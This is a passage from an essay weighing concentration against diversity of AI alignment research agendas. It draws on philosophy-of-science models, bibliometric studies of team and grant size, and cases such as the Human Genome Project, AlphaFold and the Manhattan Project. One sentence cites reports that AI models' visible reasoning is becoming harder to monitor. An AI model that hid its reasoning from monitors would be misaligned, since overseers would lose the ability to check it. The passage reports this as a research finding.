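For example, let p be 60% for crystallography and 30% for model-building, with k = 0.1 and 20 chemists. The best division is 13 and 7, which gives a 59% chance of success, compared with 52% if all 20 use crystallography. So about a third of the chemists should work on model-building, even though it is only half as promising. But with seven chemists or fewer, all of them should use crystallography. As in the budget model, a small field has more reason to concentrate than a large one.

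Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass, where the first few workers achieve little and progress speeds up once enough have joined. The community should divide if half the workforce or less is enough to bring each method to its full potential, but everyone should work on the better method if a method would need the entire workforce or more. The second case is probably the best theoretical argument for concentration. It applies to a field so small that even one agenda could use everybody, and it requires people to know which agenda is better.

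The choice also depends on urgency. Kitcher imagines two rival theories with probabilities q₁ and q₂ of being true, one of which must be right. If everyone works on the likelier theory, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses as much if it is false. If the community divides, it gains a smaller amount, u₂, when the true theory overcomes its current problems and the dispute is over. Let p be the highest chance that a true theory does this. Dividing is then better if

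p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

Time pressure makes u₁ large compared with u₂, because a divided community gets its answer later. Suppose p is 50%. If the two theories have probabilities of 60% and 40%, dividing is better when u₂ is more than 40% of u₁. If the probabilities are 80% and 20%, u₂ would have to be larger than u₁, which Kitcher's assumptions rule out, so everyone should work on the more likely theory. Short timelines can therefore favour concentration, but mostly for people who are fairly confident in one approach.

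Nobody assigns scientists to methods, so Kitcher asks what they would do if they only wanted to win a prize. As more people use a method, each has a smaller chance of winning with it, so the neglected method becomes more attractive. In the example with 20 chemists, prize-seekers would settle at 18 on crystallography and two on model-building, which gives a 56% chance of success. This is better than everyone choosing the method the evidence favors, but worse than the best division.

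The incentive to leave a popular method can fail when other methods need a critical mass of researchers, because one person who switches can't achieve anything alone. Kitcher's remedy is laboratories whose directors can move a whole group at once. Although Kitcher argues for variety in methods, this remedy favours fairly large organisations. A field could apply it by having several large groups pursue different agendas.

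Later work weakened the optimistic part of Kitcher's result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) describes a 2011 simulation by Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg in which scientists had incomplete knowledge of what others were working on or of how likely each project was to succeed. Their own choices no longer produced the best division of labor. Alignment researchers can find out roughly who is working on what, but they disagree widely about the chances of success, so there is little reason to expect ambition alone to spread them well across agendas.

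### Bad luck in a well-connected community

Kitcher's chemists know the odds. In a model that Kevin Zollman published in 2007 and developed in 2010, scientists have to learn them, partly from each other. Philosophers call it a bandit model, after the "one-armed bandit" or slot machine. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, set out the standard version, which works like this:

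1. Each scientist can use method A, which succeeds half the time, or method B, which succeeds slightly more often. Nobody knows that B is better.
2. Each scientist starts with a random opinion of both methods, about as firm as if it came from a few earlier trials.
3. In every round, all the scientists try the method that currently looks better to them a fixed number of times.
4. They update their opinions on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and switch if the other method now looks better.
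5. The rounds continue, and over time the community tends to agree on one method.

The third step is the weak one, because scientists get evidence only about the method they are using. Once everybody has switched to A, nobody tests B, so no new result can correct the mistake.

Suppose a scientist estimates that approach A works 50% of the time and approach B 60%, and her opinion of B is equivalent to having seen three successes and two failures. B actually works 55% of the time, but when she tries it ten times, it works only four. Her total for B is now seven successes out of 15, or 47%, so she switches to A. If only two colleagues hear about her trials, the others carry on with B, and their later results may bring her back. If everyone hears about them, and the others were as undecided as she was and had no better luck, the whole community may drop B at once.

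In Zollman's simulations, densely connected communities made this mistake more often than sparsely connected ones, although they reached agreement faster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several simulations built on different assumptions produced similar results. Zollman concluded that a community needs "transient diversity", which means exploring rival approaches side by side long enough to avoid dropping the best one before agreeing. In alignment, a shared forum, conferences and tools could therefore narrow the field too early, even if nobody tells researchers what to work on.

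Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied in 2017 that the effect holds only in part of the model's range. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of their finding, it occurs when there are fairly few scientists, the batches of evidence are small, and the difference between the methods is small. To illustrate why, the table gives the chance that B looks worse than A to someone who starts with the opinions of the scientist in the example and then sees a given number of trials of B.

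| Trials of B that the scientist sees | B succeeds 55% of the time | B succeeds 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 5% |
| 100 | 13% | less than 0.1% |
| 1,000 | less than 0.1% | less than 0.1% |

With more scientists or larger batches, a well-connected community sees so much evidence that bad luck rarely misleads it. Connections then mostly help.

Alignment research probably belongs to the difficult part of the range, because many agendas have only a few researchers and decisive tests are rare. There are exceptions to the lack of tests, such as the weak-to-strong training problem that Wen and colleagues gave to AI agents. Comparing approaches is also easier in the model than in alignment. The model's scientists can compare A and B on the same scale of success, but nobody has a common measure for a theorem about idealised agents and an explanation of a circuit in a neural network.

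Even where the effect holds, there are remedies other than having researchers talk to each other less. In two later simulations, fully connected communities could do better than sparse ones. In one, by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), agents occasionally got information about the method they were not using. In the other, they were slow to abandon their current theory. A funder could copy the first by reserving some money for unpopular agendas while keeping all results public. Such money is probably necessary, because Kummerfeld and Zollman also found that scientists who explore only as much as suits them individually leave too much of the exploring to others.

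So far the scientists have cared only about success. Weatherall and O'Connor add a wish to fit in. A scientist's expected payoff from method A becomes

k × (a − b) + the estimated success rate of A

where a and b are the numbers of neighbours who used A and B in the last round, and k is the strength of the wish to conform. For B, the sign of the first term is reversed. Suppose k is 0.05 and three more neighbours use A than B. The scientist will switch to B only if it seems better by more than 30 percentage points. Someone who believes that B works 75% of the time and A 50% would keep using A. In their simulations, conformity generally made it less likely that a community would agree on the better method.

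Copying success can also narrow a field. In the simulation in *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026), agents could adopt other agents' theories that seemed to be doing better than their own. The more strongly they preferred to do so, the fewer kinds of theory the community explored. A researcher who moves to whichever agenda had the most impressive results last year behaves in much the same way.

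### Increasing returns and lock-in

In Zollman's model, the better method stays better, but the community no longer recognizes it. In 1989, the economist W. Brian Arthur described another route to the wrong choice, in which competing technologies become more attractive as more people adopt them. Early chance events can then decide which one wins, and the result becomes increasingly hard to reverse.

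The following example uses invented numbers. Researchers join a field one at a time and choose between agendas A and B. Each newcomer is equally likely to lean either way. Those who lean toward A value it at 2 points more than B, and those who lean toward B value it at 5 points more than A. B is therefore the better agenda by the researchers' own standards, by 1.5 points on average. But every researcher already working on an agenda adds 1 point to its value for the next newcomer. In one possible run, eight of the first ten arrivals happen to lean toward A:

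| Researchers so far | On A | On B | Value of A to a newcomer who leans toward B | Value of B to the same newcomer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | B |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | B |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 7 | A |
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 18 | 7 | A |

After the tenth arrival, everyone joins A, including people who would have preferred B in an evenly divided field. Over many runs, A wins one time in three and B wins the rest. The outcome is usually settled after about 18 arrivals. A funder would have to offer much less to support alternatives early than late. Bringing the next B-leaning newcomer back to B would take more than 1 point after ten arrivals, but more than 11 points after twenty.

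Economists have used this idea to explain why light-water reactors came to dominate nuclear power. In research, popularity could give an agenda similar advantages. An agenda with many researchers has better software and more trained models that anyone can use. Training programmes teach its methods because they have mentors who know them. Reviewers recognise good work in it more easily than in an unfamiliar agenda, and employers advertise for people with experience of it. A student can therefore have good reasons to join the leading agenda without believing it is the best.

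The structure of a field also affects which approach it settles on. *Network Structure and Collective Intelligence in the Diffusion of Innovation* (2020) reports simulations in which people had to coordinate on one of several solutions. With two solutions, the most centralised networks settled on the best one about 96% of the time, compared with 99% for the least centralised. With ten, the most centralised networks succeeded less than 80% of the time, while decentralised networks were nearly always right. The ten-solution case is probably the closer comparison for alignment, which has many more than two agendas and a few companies and funders at its centre.

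But returns in research don't have to keep increasing. Easy results run out, and people in a crowded agenda share the credit, which is why some of Kitcher's prize-seekers go elsewhere. If crowding outweighs the benefits of working on the same agenda as others, agendas settle at stable shares and none locks in. The paper counts fit this better than they fit Arthur's model, because interpretability's share of AI safety papers did not grow between 2021 and 2025, whereas the leader's share would have kept rising in a process like the one in the table. But the counts can't rule out lock-in *within* interpretability, where one method may have pushed out others.

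### Searching where the light is

The independent alignment researcher John Wentworth made a different objection in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024). He compared the field to the drunk in the joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Wentworth had hoped that alignment would acquire a paradigm and then progress much faster, but he now called that hope "basically dead". He wrote that some paradigms had begun to form, but that the ideas that spread were about problems that are easy to work on rather than problems that could plausibly decide whether humanity survives. He thought this described the large majority of people in AI safety.

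Wentworth's argument is close to Kuhn's remark that researchers choose problems they can expect to solve. Unlike the models of Zollman and Arthur, it doesn't depend on bad luck or a head start. Any agenda with quick, publishable results will grow, whether or not it matters. So having more agendas would not necessarily help. Seventy agendas could all address easier problems, and a funder who spread money evenly among them would still be missing the hard one. The argument is therefore an objection to how the field chooses problems, and only indirectly an objection to concentration. Someone who agreed with Wentworth might even want to concentrate research on a neglected bottleneck.

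It is difficult to test, since a problem can be both tractable and important. But if an agenda is popular for the wrong reason, some things should look different:

- Newcomers would keep arriving after the agenda failed an important test, as long as its tools still produced papers. If people were following the evidence, recruitment should fall, although some researchers would rightly stay. Lee Sharkey's description of interpretability as a series of "waves" suggests one place to look for this.
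- Its researchers would struggle to name, in advance, a result that would make them leave.
- It would do well on tasks that its own researchers designed, and poorly against simple alternatives on tasks that other people chose.
- People who had invested in its methods would rate it much more highly than informed people who had not.

None of these would be conclusive. A young agenda may fail against simple alternatives because its tools are immature, and specialists may rate it highly because they know more about it than others do. The first and third are the most useful because they depend on what people do and what methods achieve, while the other two depend on what people say. An agenda that passed all four could still be irrelevant to superintelligent AI if every available test used weaker systems.

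Wentworth's side also needs to support its case. One critic replied that many of the "core hard problems" are observations that people don't understand something, and give a researcher no place to start. Another pointed out that speculating about idealised agents is fun and involves less drudgery than running experiments. An unpopular agenda could therefore also attract followers for the wrong reasons. A more sympathetic commenter thought that the field would eventually solve the real problems by moving from one tractable problem to the next, but that this would take far too long. On that view, the dispute is mainly about how much time is left.

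The simplest counter-argument is that researchers may agree because the evidence supports their view. By 1804 almost all chemists had rejected phlogiston, and they were right. Much early alignment theory predates capable general-purpose models that researchers could experiment on. Once such models existed, moving from theory to experiments may have been a sensible response to new information, and some alignment researchers describe it that way.

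Agreement is good evidence if people reach it separately. Suppose 11 researchers each have a 60% chance of picking the better of two agendas. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If ten of them copy the eleventh, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, although the agreement looks more impressive. Weatherall and O'Connor note that conformity can still improve a group's beliefs, because following the majority is a crude way of pooling separate evidence. So a funder who sees a popular agenda should want to know how its researchers chose it. Asking people for their judgements before they see anyone else's would be one easy way to find out.

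Even well-founded agreement can go out of date when the thing an agenda studies changes. This is happening with AI models' visible reasoning, which is becoming less informative, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this trend to more capable models.

A few people can be enough to keep an alternative approach alive. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous calculations showing that no force could move the continents. A few geologists, above all Alexander du Toit, went on developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, which later proved right. Kitcher thought the community was better off for having them, even if most geologists were reasonable to reject the theory. Du Toit did not need a large team or expensive equipment. A few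 people could keep agent foundations going in the same way, but an alternative approach to interpretability might have fixed costs that are too high for such a small group.

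## Statistics on team size, grant size and crowded fields

Researchers have used databases of papers, patents and grants to test these models by comparing large teams with small ones, crowded fields with less crowded ones, and large grants with small ones. These tests are rough, because citations are easier to count than discoveries and most of the studies compare groups that already differed in other ways.

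### Large teams and disruptive papers

The best-known study of team size is by Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans, from 2019. They examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014, and concluded that large teams tend to develop existing ideas while small teams tend to disrupt them. Their measure was the disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith had introduced for patents two years earlier. The idea is that if later authors cite a paper without the earlier work it drew on, the paper has probably replaced that work. If they cite the paper and its sources together, it has probably added to them. Zheng and Hou (2025), in *Synergy, not size*, describe the index, which is

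D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

where i is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. D runs from −1 to 1. The table works it out for two invented papers with 40 citations each.

| | Cite only the new paper (i) | Cite both (j) | Cite only its references (k) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
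| Paper A | 30 | 10 | 60 | 0.20 |
| Paper B | 10 | 30 | 60 | −0.20 |
| Paper A with one more reference, to a very popular paper | 30 | 10 | 360 | 0.05 |
| Paper A with its references missing from the database | 40 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Wu, Wang and Evans found that solo authors were about as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Most of the difference remained when they compared papers by the same person in teams of different sizes, so original people's preference for working alone can't fully explain it. However, the data can't rule out that people join large teams because a problem calls for careful development of a known idea.

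Good work can score low. One of the paper's examples is a 1995 experiment that produced a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that theorists had predicted 70 years earlier. Later papers usually cited the experiment alongside the original theory, so it scored well below zero, but it helped win Wolfgang Ketterle a Nobel Prize. Much of what Kuhn called normal science would score low too. These results count in favour of large teams if the main ideas for aligning AI already exist and mostly need developing, but against them if those ideas are still missing.

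Critics of the index have focused on the problems in the last two rows of the table. Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that a widely reported fall in disruption since 1945 came largely from papers whose references were missing from the database. They looked up 100 papers that supposedly had no references and found that 93 had some. Park, Leahey and Funk, who had reported the fall, replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that the critics' dataset was unusually poor and included Dr. Seuss books. When they removed all the papers that lacked references from that dataset, they still found a fall of about 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. The dispute is about change over time, but missing references could also distort comparisons between teams of different sizes, because editorials and book reviews, for example, usually have one author and few references.

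The other problem is that reference lists have grown longer, which pushes disruption scores toward zero. Alexander Petersen and colleagues reanalysed 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 with this in mind, and found that the link between team size and disruption was very weak and turned positive for teams of eight or more. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) objects that this analysis left out papers with fewer than ten references, and so perhaps some of the most disruptive ones. Its inventory covers 105 studies, most of which report falling disruption, including some that don't use citations. The inventory is useful evidence that the index measures something real, although three of the paper's five authors are Park, Leahey and Funk. Few of the studies are about team size, but one by Nicholas Coles found in 29 million papers that very large teams tend to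 build on existing lines of thinking.

Even if the effect of team size is real, it may be too small to guide a funder. *Structural Diversity Drives Disruptive Scientific Innovation* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses 260 million papers and estimates that, other things being equal, a team of twelve scores only about 0.02 to 0.04 standard deviations lower than a team of three. Its full model, which includes discipline and year, explains 1.4% of the variation between papers.

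Peng and colleagues measured team composition by counting the separate groups of past co-authors in each team and dividing by team size, so a team of six made up of two established trios would score 2/6. Teams with higher scores wrote more disruptive papers, and the advantage was greater for large teams. In their model, the disadvantage of size disappears for teams about 1.8 standard deviations above the average score. But large teams may find a high score harder to reach, so controlling for it could hide part of the effect of size. Disruption also rose after a 2012 change in American funding rules that encouraged work across institutions, but the researchers had no comparison group and don't treat this as proof that the change caused the rise.

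A large alignment organisation might therefore lose little originality if it hired from several research communities. AI safety and AI ethics, for example, are largely separate. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) covers 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and reports 83.1% homophily, meaning that most links stay within one of the two fields.

Zheng and Hou also play down team size. In a study of 14.3 million papers, they attribute 75% to 85% of the link between team composition and disruption to "synergy", the benefit of working together. But they calculate synergy from team size and from how common each size is in a discipline, so their analysis can't really separate synergy from size. They estimate that synergy peaks at about four authors in physics, six in biology and one in philosophy. If areas of alignment research differ as much, a good team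 size for interpretability could be a poor one for agent foundations.

### Specialists and generalists

Benjamin Jones (2009) gave a reason to expect that research will increasingly need large, specialised teams. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can contribute. People can study for longer, or they can learn a narrower area and work with others who know the rest. Jones found in American patent records that inventors were becoming older at their first patent, more specialised and more likely to work in teams. Average team size grew by about 17% a decade. Inventors also specialised more and worked in teams more in areas where new inventions drew on more existing knowledge.

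These trends show how inventors coped with the burden, but they don't show that inventors would have done better with even larger teams. The burden also varies across alignment. Interpretability is young, so newcomers can produce publishable work within months, whereas agent foundations may require years of mathematics. Jones's argument is about combining people with different expertise on one problem, which a field with enough people could do for each of twenty agendas.

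Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, found evidence against specialised teams in 49 million publications by 3 million scientists. They measured how quickly the number of fields F in which a scientist has worked grows with the number of papers N, using

F ~ N^β

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon had a β of 0.72, so doubling his papers meant about 65% more fields. Giovanni Abbiendi, a specialised physicist, had a β of 0.23, so doubling his papers meant about 17% more. Teams in which every scientist had an above-average β wrote highly disruptive papers more often than mixed or specialised teams, even when the teams' references covered the same number of fields.

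Part of this result could come from how the index is calculated. Generalists who are new to a field may leave out its standard references, which makes k smaller and can raise D even if the idea is ordinary. Generalists also published fewer papers a year. Lin and colleagues' results support letting researchers move between agendas. They can do this in a concentrated field too, but moving becomes less useful as the number of agendas falls.

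### Crowded fields

Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) argued that when a field becomes very large, readers can't keep up with new papers and go on citing the ones everybody knows, so it is harder for new ideas to gain attention. In 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, the lists of most-cited papers changed more slowly in larger fields, and new papers were less likely to ever join them. The share of papers with a positive disruption index was about 49% in a field that published 1,000 papers a year and 13% in one that published 100,000.

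Fields usually grow over time, so it is hard to separate the effect of size from other changes in science. *The Gerontocratization of Science* (Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2024) tried to do this with a simulation. It first confirmed that the list of the 50 most-cited papers in each discipline now changes less from year to year than it used to. It then simulated an exponentially growing literature in which authors discover some papers at random but are more likely to cite those that already have many citations. Growth alone was enough to slow the turnover of top papers in the simulation, though it could still be a minor cause in real science.

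Crowding may also make originality less rewarding. Zeng, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Disruptive papers in science are losing impact*, examined 482,566 physics papers. Disruptive papers received more citations than average before 1960 and fewer after 2000, and they did worse in larger subfields. A researcher with an unusual idea might therefore get less attention in a popular agenda than in a neglected one, unless colleagues deliberately look for such ideas.

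Alignment is probably too small for the worst of these effects. Even if everyone in AI safety worked on one agenda, it would have far fewer papers than the fields where Chu and Evans found the least disruption. But the number of AI safety papers published each year grew elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, and at that rate it would pass 10,000 in 2027.

AI research is a partial exception to the pattern. A study of 646,100 AI papers found that disruption fell until 2014 and then rose as deep learning became dominant. A field can apparently become more disruptive while it grows quickly and converges on one approach. But this convergence followed a striking technical success, and a separate study found that AI patents had become less disruptive over the past two decades.

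Shared tools can draw people toward the same problems even in a small field. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared natural-science papers that used AI methods with papers that didn't. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, but the AI papers covered 4.63% less ground, measured by the spread of their content. The paper linked this narrowing to the availability of data, since AI was used most where data were plentiful. The effect was modest, and the study did not include computer science. Still, the result fits Wentworth's complaint about the streetlight effect, and it suggests that funders of shared alignment tools should check which problems those tools leave out.

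### When a leading scientist dies

Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) came closer than most researchers to establishing cause and effect. They compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose leading scientists lived. An early death has little to do with whether a subfield was about to change direction, so a difference that appears afterwards is probably due to the scientist's death.

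After a star scientist died, their collaborators published less in the subfield, while other scientists published 8.6% more on average. Much of the new work came from outsiders. It drew on different earlier research and was unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a living leader, and they entered less readily where the remaining researchers formed a close-knit group.

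This is evidence that gathering junior researchers around Kidd's scarce research leads could have a drawback. *Don't follow the leader* (2023) reports that early-career scientists who worked with superstars received more citations per paper, but their own work was less innovative than that of a group who had started out innovative without such collaborations. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one based on deaths, because the second group was selected for its innovation.

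Neither study shows that a field would be better off without its leaders. The life sciences have thousands of established laboratories that can move into a subfield when an opportunity appears. If a leading alignment researcher left, there might be nobody ready to take over, particularly in an agenda with three or four people.

### Impact per dollar

Jean-Michel Fortin and David Currie (2013) reasoned that giving a few researchers large grants produces more than giving many researchers small ones only if impact rises faster than funding, a condition they could test. If impact grew in proportion to the square root of funding, for example, four grants of $250,000 would produce twice as much impact as one grant of $1 million.

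"Big Science vs. Little Science" (Fortin and Currie, 2013) examined university researchers in three disciplines who had grants from Canada's main science and engineering council, and counted their papers, citations and highly cited articles over four years. Researchers with more money had more impact, but the relation was weak and usually flattened out, so impact per dollar was lower for large grants. Researchers whose funding increased did not predictably do better. Councils try to give more money to better researchers, which should make large grants look more effective than they are, so the result is more convincing. But these were ordinary grants to individuals, and the study can't show what would happen if a funder built a laboratory.

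Kaare Aagaard, Alexander Kladakis and Mathias Nielsen reviewed the wider literature in 2020, screening 3,567 articles and examining 92 closely. Most of the arguments favoured spreading money more widely, and many of the empirical studies found that returns stayed level or diminished as grants grew. However, the studies mostly measured performance by papers and citations, a weakness that carries over to the review.

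Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023), in *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, linked 182,810 Japanese grants in life science and medicine to keywords that were about to become much more common. Researchers with larger grants used more of these keywords, but funding was most productive in grants below 5 million yen (about $45,000 at 110 yen to the dollar).

There are two reasons not to copy that figure. First, Ohniwa and colleagues counted only the lead researcher's papers, which probably understates the output of large grants with many staff. Second, Japanese grants of this kind don't pay the lead researcher's salary. A small grant goes to someone who already has a job and a laboratory, whereas an independent alignment researcher may need the grant to cover rent, computing and everything else.

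The best size also seems to depend on the discipline. *How large of a grant size is appropriate?* (Duan, 2022) studied Chinese grants after a large increase in funding in 2011. The estimates suggested that physics projects should not grow further, geography projects needed more money, and management projects needed more people. Each sample had about 150 to 300 projects. Duan excluded projects that produced no papers, so the method can't show whether larger grants make complete failure less likely.

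Existing grants can show diminishing returns even when fixed costs are high, because researchers who already have laboratories have mostly paid those costs. In *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues (2025) report that most studies find diminishing returns, but concede that nobody could build telescopes, particle accelerators or supercomputers out of small grants. They add that the evidence doesn't come from randomised trials and so can't support strong claims about causes.

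### Picking winners before a deadline

Anyone who wants to concentrate funding has to choose what to fund, and expert reviewers have had limited success at this. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe two analyses of about 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health. In the first, projects with better review scores produced more citations and patents. In the second, nearly all of this predictive power came from the top 2% of scores. Between the top 2% and the top 20%, where most funding decisions fall, the scores were hardly better than chance at identifying the more successful projects.

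Early funding decisions also had lasting effects. In another cited study, applicants who just made the cut in a funding competition later accumulated more than twice as much money as those who just missed it, partly because the losers stopped applying. If alignment funders behave similarly, a close decision between two agendas could lead to a large difference in people and tools within a few years, even if neither had produced better results.

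Choosing among agendas may be easier than choosing among good proposals in one field, because agendas differ more. It may also be harder, because reviewers of medical grants at least agree on what a successful project looks like. None of the large datasets counts agendas in the sense used here.

The studies also don't account for a deadline like alignment's. They often measure citations over five years or more, so a paper that succeeds slowly still counts as a success. Wu, Wang and Evans found that large teams tended to build on recent, popular work and got attention quickly, while small teams drew on older work and succeeded later, if at all. A field with only a few years left might therefore reasonably prefer large teams, provided they are developing the right ideas.

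## Large coordinated projects in other sciences

Databases of papers and grants contain few efforts as large as Operation Warp Speed, which Aschenbrenner presented as a model, so both sides also argue from history. Supporters of concentration cite the Human Genome Project and protein structure prediction, while opponents cite expensive disappointments in neuroscience, computing and medicine. What people knew at the start matters in each case, as does whether they pooled agendas, organisations, tools or standards.

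### Reading the human genome

The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. Its American funders planned to spend $3 billion over 15 years. The project finished two years early, in 2003, for about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. It left out about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time couldn't handle. Another group filled most of these gaps in 2022.

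The Human Genome Project used a sequencing method that Frederick Sanger had published in 1977. Researchers knew it worked, although it was at first far too slow and expensive for a whole human genome. They practised on the smaller genomes of bacteria, yeast and a worm while the machines improved. They also agreed that a finished sequence could have at most one error in 10,000 letters. Laboratories could work on different stretches of DNA at the same time. The work was close to the predictable, divisible kind for which pooling did best in the arithmetic of research teams.

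About 20 centres in six countries worked on the Human Genome Project, and in 1996 they agreed to release new sequence within a day. They shared a goal, a method, data and standards, but had different employers. In 1998 a company, Celera, began competing with the project. It planned to break the whole genome into fragments at once and have computers reassemble them, without first mapping where each piece belonged. The public project sped up, and both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera used the public data as well as its own, so the race was not a clean test of the two methods.

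Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, suggests the genome project as a better model for collaborations between government, universities and companies. He notes that the sequence arguably had little immediate use and the benefits came from new tools and methods. Alignment researchers can hope for similar benefits from a large project, but they have no goal as easy to check as a sequence with a maximum error rate.

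### Protein structures and a common test

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists spent half a century trying to calculate the shape from the sequence. In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) says that some of those groups may have succeeded because they already knew the structures they were predicting.

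In 1994 a group led by John Moult therefore started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which takes place every two years:

1. The organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have recently determined, or are about to, but have not released.
2. Teams send in their predictions, usually within three weeks.
3. Assessors compare the predictions with the real structures without knowing which team made which.
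4. Everyone meets to discuss what worked.

The main score, introduced in the third round, is the average of the percentages of the protein's amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions. If those percentages are 40, 60, 80 and 100, the score is 70. A score of about 20 is little better than random, 50 means the overall shape is right, and above 80 most details are right too.

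The test did not guarantee progress, and scores hardly improved between the fifth round in 2002 and the twelfth in 2016. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) describes two main programmes that researchers followed during these years. One simulated the physical forces within a protein, which was attractive in theory but very hard for even moderate-sized proteins. The other used evolutionary evidence, since two positions in a protein that tend to mutate together across related species are probably in contact. Researchers had considered this idea since the first round, but their maps of these contacts were poor until better statistical methods arrived around 2010 and deep learning in 2017.

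DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first entered in 2018. Its program, AlphaFold, won but gave the best prediction for only about a third of the targets. DeepMind then rebuilt the program on different principles and reached a median score of 92.4 in 2020. For the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the next best entries were below 60. One assessor said the team was either close to solving the problem or cheating. Lupas and colleagues had failed for almost ten years to interpret their experimental data on one protein, but they readily solved its structure with AlphaFold's prediction.

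A well-funded company team took the last step, as supporters of concentration can fairly point out, but the field had pooled data and standards while researchers pursued competing approaches. Experimenters had deposited structures in a public database for decades, which Lupas and colleagues estimate cost many billions of dollars of public money. An outside academic, Mohammed AlQuraishi, had proposed training the whole system from sequence to structure, and another important component came from language processing. A funder who had picked the leading approach in 2005 would probably not have picked the one that eventually succeeded.

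Even here, sharing had a drawback. For the protein that had resisted interpretation, 12 of the 20 highest-ranked entries came from a single public prediction server, some with small adjustments, so the 20 entries contained far fewer than 20 independent attempts.

### Benchmarks in machine learning

Machine learning's version of CASP is the benchmark, a public dataset with an agreed score. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Bernard Koch and David Peterson (2024) use interviews and computational analysis to trace how benchmarks came to dominate the field. Until the late 1980s, AI researchers mostly explored freely and judged each other's work by peer review and theory. After funders lost patience and cut their support, the American government used benchmarks to steer the field towards measurable progress on tasks of military and commercial interest.

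Koch and Peterson argue that judging programs by a common test made AI research much faster. People who disagreed about what intelligence is could still agree on which program made fewer errors. Newcomers knew what to work on, and funders could see progress without understanding the theory. A common test can also help an unpopular approach. Most of the field had neglected neural networks for years, but in 2012 one entered the ImageNet competition for recognising objects in photographs and had an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. After that, sceptics could no longer ignore them.

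The same system then narrowed the field to what Koch and Peterson call a monoculture of ever larger deep learning models. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy and gave little credit for explaining a result or using less energy. New approaches usually score worse than mature ones at first, so researchers had little reason to develop them. Koch and Peterson consider AI's success a challenge to the belief that science needs free exploration to progress, and they don't conclude that narrowing the field was a bad trade.

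CASP's example supports common standards in alignment research, but it also shows the need to choose them carefully. CASP uses new proteins every time, so nobody can tune a program to the answers, and its score closely matches what biologists wanted to know. The score covers only a protein's final shape, though, not how it folds or how it changes as it works. An alignment benchmark would have to use today's models to stand in for more capable ones, which leaves a much larger gap between what is measured and what researchers want to know. Interpretability researchers have started to build their own benchmarks.

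### Several methods in one organisation

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, was a single organisation that pursued several methods at once, as Lenfle (2011) explains in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*. People who call for a "Manhattan Project" usually have in mind one big push in one direction. When the original project started, physicists understood the principle of a nuclear chain reaction but little else. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, once asked the scientists how accurately they knew the amount of material needed for a bomb. They said within a factor of ten, and he compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

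The Manhattan Project pursued two possible explosives, uranium-235 and plutonium. Scientists had identified seven ways of separating uranium-235, and the project eventually used three. The Los Alamos laboratory mainly worked on a "gun" that fired one piece of material into another. As a backup, a small group worked on implosion, which squeezes a plutonium core from all sides.

In the summer of 1944, measurements showed that a gun-type bomb could not work with plutonium from a reactor, because the chain reaction would start too early. Within two weeks, Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, reorganised it to concentrate on implosion, the design used in the Nagasaki bomb. None of the uranium enrichment processes had performed well enough alone, so the managers arranged them in sequence, each feeding the next.

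This is the staged strategy from the budget model, in which a funder tries several agendas and concentrates after a test. It supports both large organisations and parallel work. It gives less support to having dozens of agendas, because RAND Corporation economists who studied military research in the 1950s concluded that the benefit of further attempts fell quickly after three or four.

The money also went mostly to construction. Wellerstein reports that the two sites producing uranium and plutonium took about 80% of the spending and Los Alamos only 4%. The total came to $2 billion, five times an early estimate. Because the project was secret, hardly anyone had the chance to debate the overruns or the change of purpose from deterring a German bomb to using an American one against Japan.

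### Expensive bets on one approach

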